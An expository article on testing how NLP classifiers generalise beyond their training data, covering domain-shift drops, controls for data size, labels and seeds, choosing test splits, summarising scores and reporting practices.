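Suppose a tester scores the abuse classifier on three splits and gets 94% on held-back posts from its training forums, 88% on a new forum and 63% on a cluster of posts that an algorithm picked out. The posts in the cluster might be hard for any model, or badly labelled, or the training set might have been smaller. The tester should check for such causes before concluding that the classifier fails on the cluster because those posts are out-of-distribution. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) notes that this has become the most common explanation for poor scores outside an official test set, although NLP has no formal definition of "out-of-distribution".

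### Is the new test harder for everyone?

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, compare the tested model with one trained on the new kind of text. They define two drops:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, such as the gaming forum. ST is that model's score on the target domain, such as the parenting forum. TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain.

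In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 points in each case. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so training on A instead lowered the score on B by only 5 points. A model trained on C scores just 70 on C, which is lower than the model trained on A, so C is simply a harder domain.

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 such shifts with 21 models on seven tasks. In most tasks, a model's score on a new domain depended more on how hard that domain was than on how well the model did on its source domain. For fine-tuned models that write questions, ST had a rank correlation of 0.95 with TT and −0.28 with SS. The exception was a task in which models judge opinions about particular features of a product. In that task, ST's correlation with TT was only 0.10 and the average drop was over 20 points, so the change of domain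 itself substantially lowered scores.

Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled text from the new domain to train a model, which often isn't available. In that case, people can answer a sample of the test items instead. Godbole and Jia note that human accuracy fell from 88% to 78% on the hardest test made by adversarial filtering, a method that removes items models find easy. A model that scores 78% on that test has matched human accuracy, even if it scored 90% on the standard test.

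Some items can't be solved. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on making models less sensitive to the wording of instructions, Sadrieh (2026) removed instructions that no model could follow without more context. One asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the expected answer was "other location". Leaving such items in lowers every model's worst-case score for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

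### Training size, labels and answer length

Training size is the easiest thing to equalise across splits. If one split leaves 8,000 training posts and another leaves 5,000, the tester can randomly cut the larger set to 5,000. Calderon and colleagues equalised training size by giving every domain within a task the same amount of labelled data.

Label balance needs more care, because a method can exploit a known imbalance. In *VQA-CP*, a set of questions about images, the common answers differ between training and test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that many methods scored well on it by reversing the pattern of answers in the training data. To get an in-distribution score, researchers retrained these methods on the more balanced original dataset, so the two scores came from different models. Reversing the pattern had less effect on the balanced data and did less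 harm. When the same trained model was used for both tests, in-distribution performance dropped significantly. Both scores in a generalisation gap should therefore come from one trained model.

Reweighting the old scores to match the new mix of answer types can show how much of a gap comes from that change. For Miller and colleagues' question-answering models, this predicted a loss of only 2 to 3 F1 points on Reddit posts, but the models actually lost 14. They also grouped questions by how many annotators gave the same answer. If a model does badly only where annotators disagree, the labels or the questions may be the problem.

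Answer length affects scores whenever models write text. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, will get 90% of ten-token answers exactly right but only 61% of 50-token answers, with no change in ability. Giving partial credit doesn't remove the problem. For a thesis, Sadrieh scored answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, using one split with new examples of the training tasks and another with new tasks. The training tasks included summaries, which score lower on this measure than short fixed answers do. Sadrieh therefore warns that absolute scores on the two splits can't be compared, and compares only the ranking of the training methods, which was nearly the same on both.

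### Repeating the training

A gap measured in one training run may be an accident of that run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary development data, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on items like recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

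Averaging over several seeds makes the score more reliable, but it is still rough. Kim and Linzen found a standard deviation of about seven points between runs on COGS, so the average of five runs would have a standard error of about three points.

Repeating the fine-tuning also leaves the pretraining unchanged. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Fine-tuning then taught them to work out angles between lines joining cities, using either cities in the Americas or cities elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups.

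Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models had finished pretraining with nearly the same loss. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. In-distribution accuracy was a poor guide to generalisation, since its median was 0.89 and models that never generalised scored as high as those that did. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, and the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the borderline.

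These are tiny models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large language models. But a tester who downloads a pretrained model has only one pretraining run and can't repeat it. Results on a held-out split are then evidence about that particular model, and much weaker evidence about its design or how its developer trained it.

### Adding a few held-out examples to training

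Once a gap has survived these checks, the tester can try to find out whether the training data or the model caused it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, continue training the model on a few examples of the difficult kind, then repeat both tests. If the gap closes, the original data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably can't handle this kind of example. If the score on the original test falls, that suggests the two datasets conflict, for example because they have different mixes of labels.

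This was tried on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One difficult test added the irrelevant words "and false is not true" to a sentence. After training on 100 such examples, one model recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy. Training on misspelled words barely helped.

A closed gap doesn't prove that the model has learned the skill, however. On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the gap but lowered the original score. Liu and colleagues found that they could answer over 80% of that test correctly with three simple rules. For example, 35% of its items contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label. The method is also uninformative when nearly all the difficult examples share one label, because the model can learn to give that label.

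The website's owner may care more about the cost of a repair than about the diagnosis. If 100 labelled posts from the parenting forum close the gap, labelling them is probably cheaper than looking for a better model.

### Choosing a small set

For most purposes, a tester needs one in-distribution test, one split for each change expected in use, and one computed split to look for unexpected weaknesses. The website's operators expect new forums and new slang, so they need a split by forum, a split by date and a computed split, such as one by cluster.

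One training run can cover most of this. The tester trains on posts written before 2026 from every forum but one. A random sample of those posts, held back from training, is the in-distribution test. Later posts from the same forums test the change over time, and pre-2026 posts from the excluded forum test the change of source. All three scores come from the same model and training set, which satisfies two of the checks above. However, the model trains on less data than the final version will have.

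The computed split needs its own training run because its test posts are scattered through the data. When retraining takes a lot of compute, this split should usually be dropped first, since its score doesn't predict performance under conditions the owner expects. The tester can instead look at results on the least probable tenth of the held-back posts without retraining, though this won't show what happens when a whole region is missing from training. A researcher who studies robustness might reasonably keep the computed split and drop the date split instead.

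If there is money for one more run, the owner will probably learn more from leaving out a second forum than from adding a second computed split, because scores can vary a lot between sources. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive because the number of experiments grows with the square of the number of domains. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues limited their tests of prompted models to three domains and 600 examples per task.

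### Splits that no longer reveal a problem

Researchers often train on one public dataset and test on another, reusing a pair from earlier papers. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked whether such pairs are still informative. They collected the pairs from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and kept the 101 whose training dataset was commonly used for these tests. They then fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, averaging results over three seeds.

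For 14 of the dataset pairs, at least one model scored over 90% in-distribution and lost no more than three points on the other dataset. Gupta and colleagues advise against further robustness research that uses only these pairs. For example, models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI but poorly on DNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs.

Most pairs for checking claims and spotting paraphrases were still difficult, and no reading comprehension model met the standard on any pair. Some tests designed to be difficult also remained hard. The best result on PAWS, whose paired sentences share most of their words, was 50.9%, about 42 points below the same model's in-distribution score.

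A pair counts as solved here if any one of 19 models passes, so a tester's own model could still fail on it. The three-point allowance is also generous at high accuracy, since a fall from 97% to 94% doubles the number of errors. Testing more models can only add solved pairs, and these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the list is probably much longer by now.

### One set of scores, two winners

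The following scores are invented. Two abuse classifiers take four tests, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back posts from the training forums | 94 | 90 |
| Later posts from the same forums | 91 | 87 |
| Posts from a new forum | 88 | 84 |
| Cluster chosen by an algorithm | 63 | 71 |
| **Average** | 84 | 83 |
| **Worst case** | 63 | 71 |
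| **Largest gap** | 31 | 19 |

(The cluster has its own training run, so its gap needs held-back posts from that run. Assume that the classifiers score 94 and 90 on those too.)

The average favours A. It supports the claim that A is better on a mixture of all four kinds of post in equal amounts. No real website is likely to have that mixture. The average also depends on which tests the tester includes. Without the held-back posts, both classifiers average exactly 80.7.

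A weighted average is more useful if the owner can estimate the weights. A leads by four points on three of the tests and trails by eight on the cluster, so A is the better choice overall unless more than a third of next year's posts resemble the cluster.

The worst case favours B, which supports the claim that B has the less serious weakness among those tested. If the cluster contains threats against one group of users, the owner might prefer B even if such posts are rare. But adding splits can make the worst case worse but never better, so comparing the worst case from a paper that used ten splits with that from a paper that used three is unfair. The worst case can also rest on very little data. With only 100 posts in the cluster, the margin of error on the eight-point difference would be about 13 points if the two scores were independent.

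Averages can also hide large weaknesses. In Calderon and colleagues' sentiment task, RoBERTa-large lost 3.0 points on average when the domain changed, but its worst source drop was 13.9 points. A worst-case score is also an average over the items in that test. Sadrieh found that the worst instruction varied between examples, so comparing the best and worst instruction for a whole dataset missed 54% of the variation on individual examples. Publishing the model's answer to each item lets readers look for these differences.

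The gap isn't a good way to choose between models, because it shows only how much accuracy a model loses. Calderon and colleagues prompted the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It lost only 0.3 F1 points when its worked examples came from another domain, while the best fine-tuned model lost 2.0 when its training data came from another domain. But Llama 2 scored 56.3 on the new domains, and the fine-tuned model scored 89.0.

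Rank order is safer when the tests differ in difficulty or answer length. A comes first on three of the four tests, which supports a claim that it usually wins, but the ranks don't show that it lost the fourth by twice the margin of any of its wins.

A report should give the score on every split, with margins of error, and then whichever summary suits the decision being made. Readers who prefer a different summary can calculate it from the separate scores, but they can't recover those scores from an average. Claims that one model beats another also need a paired significance test on each split.

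### Evaluation cards and checklists

Hupkes and colleagues designed the GenBench evaluation card to go into a paper. It partly shows what each split was for, which a table of scores does not. The card is a small grid with a row for each of the five axes of their taxonomy. Authors give each experiment a symbol and put it in the boxes that apply, so a single card can describe several experiments. The GenBench website has a tool for making cards.

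The card would quickly show a reader that a paper had, for instance, tested only artificial shifts while claiming practical relevance. It is less useful for telling similar tests apart, since the website's splits by forum and by date could fall in the same box on every row. The card also has no place for training sizes, seeds, label balance or scores, so it can't replace a description of the splits.

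*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a disclosure card for evaluations in general, after finding persistent problems with reproducibility, accessibility and governance in current reporting.

Conferences also make authors complete checklists, but these contain little about the choice of split. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms of evaluation methods into 22 concerns about data, metrics, hypotheses and reporting. Two of these deal directly with splits. One is how the training and test data are related, including overlap between them and mismatch with real use. The other is whether to test on typical examples or search for failures, which the reviewers conclude should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

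They then checked which concerns appear in two major checklists. The one used by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) covers 8 of the 22, and the one used by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covers 6. Both include a question about the details of the training and test split, but not about why a random or an adversarial split was chosen, so authors can answer it by giving the number of examples in each part. The ACL checklist also discourages tuning on held-out data.

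According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences must include the completed checklist. Readers can now see the answers and spot careless ones more easily, but the missing question is still not on the checklist.

### Keeping the predefined split

Even testers who distrust the predefined split should report a new model's score on it along with their other results. This lets readers compare the model with earlier ones and gives authors less freedom to pick a test that suits them.

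That freedom can make one of two equally good classifiers look noticeably better. Suppose two such classifiers disagree on 100 of 1,000 test posts. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of one percentage point. An author who drew twenty independent test sets and reported only the most flattering one would show a lead of about 1.9 points on average, which is larger than many published improvements. Random splits of one dataset overlap, so the lead would be somewhat smaller. With biased splits, the author can also choose the rule for making them. In the invented example, leaving out the cluster would make A look better on every test.

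Authors can answer this objection by fixing the new splits before they run any model on them. They should publish the list of items in each part and name in advance the models, the number of seeds and the summary that will decide the result. They should also keep the test data out of all tuning and use a tune split or ordinary development data instead. Publishing the splits prevents authors from changing the test after a disappointing score, but the publication date doesn't prove that nobody looked at the results first, especially if the dataset is already public.

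Results on the new splits can't be compared with earlier results on the old split unless the authors rerun the older systems on the new splits. If other researchers adopt the new splits, more comparisons will become available, but the problems of repeated use and contamination will also grow.
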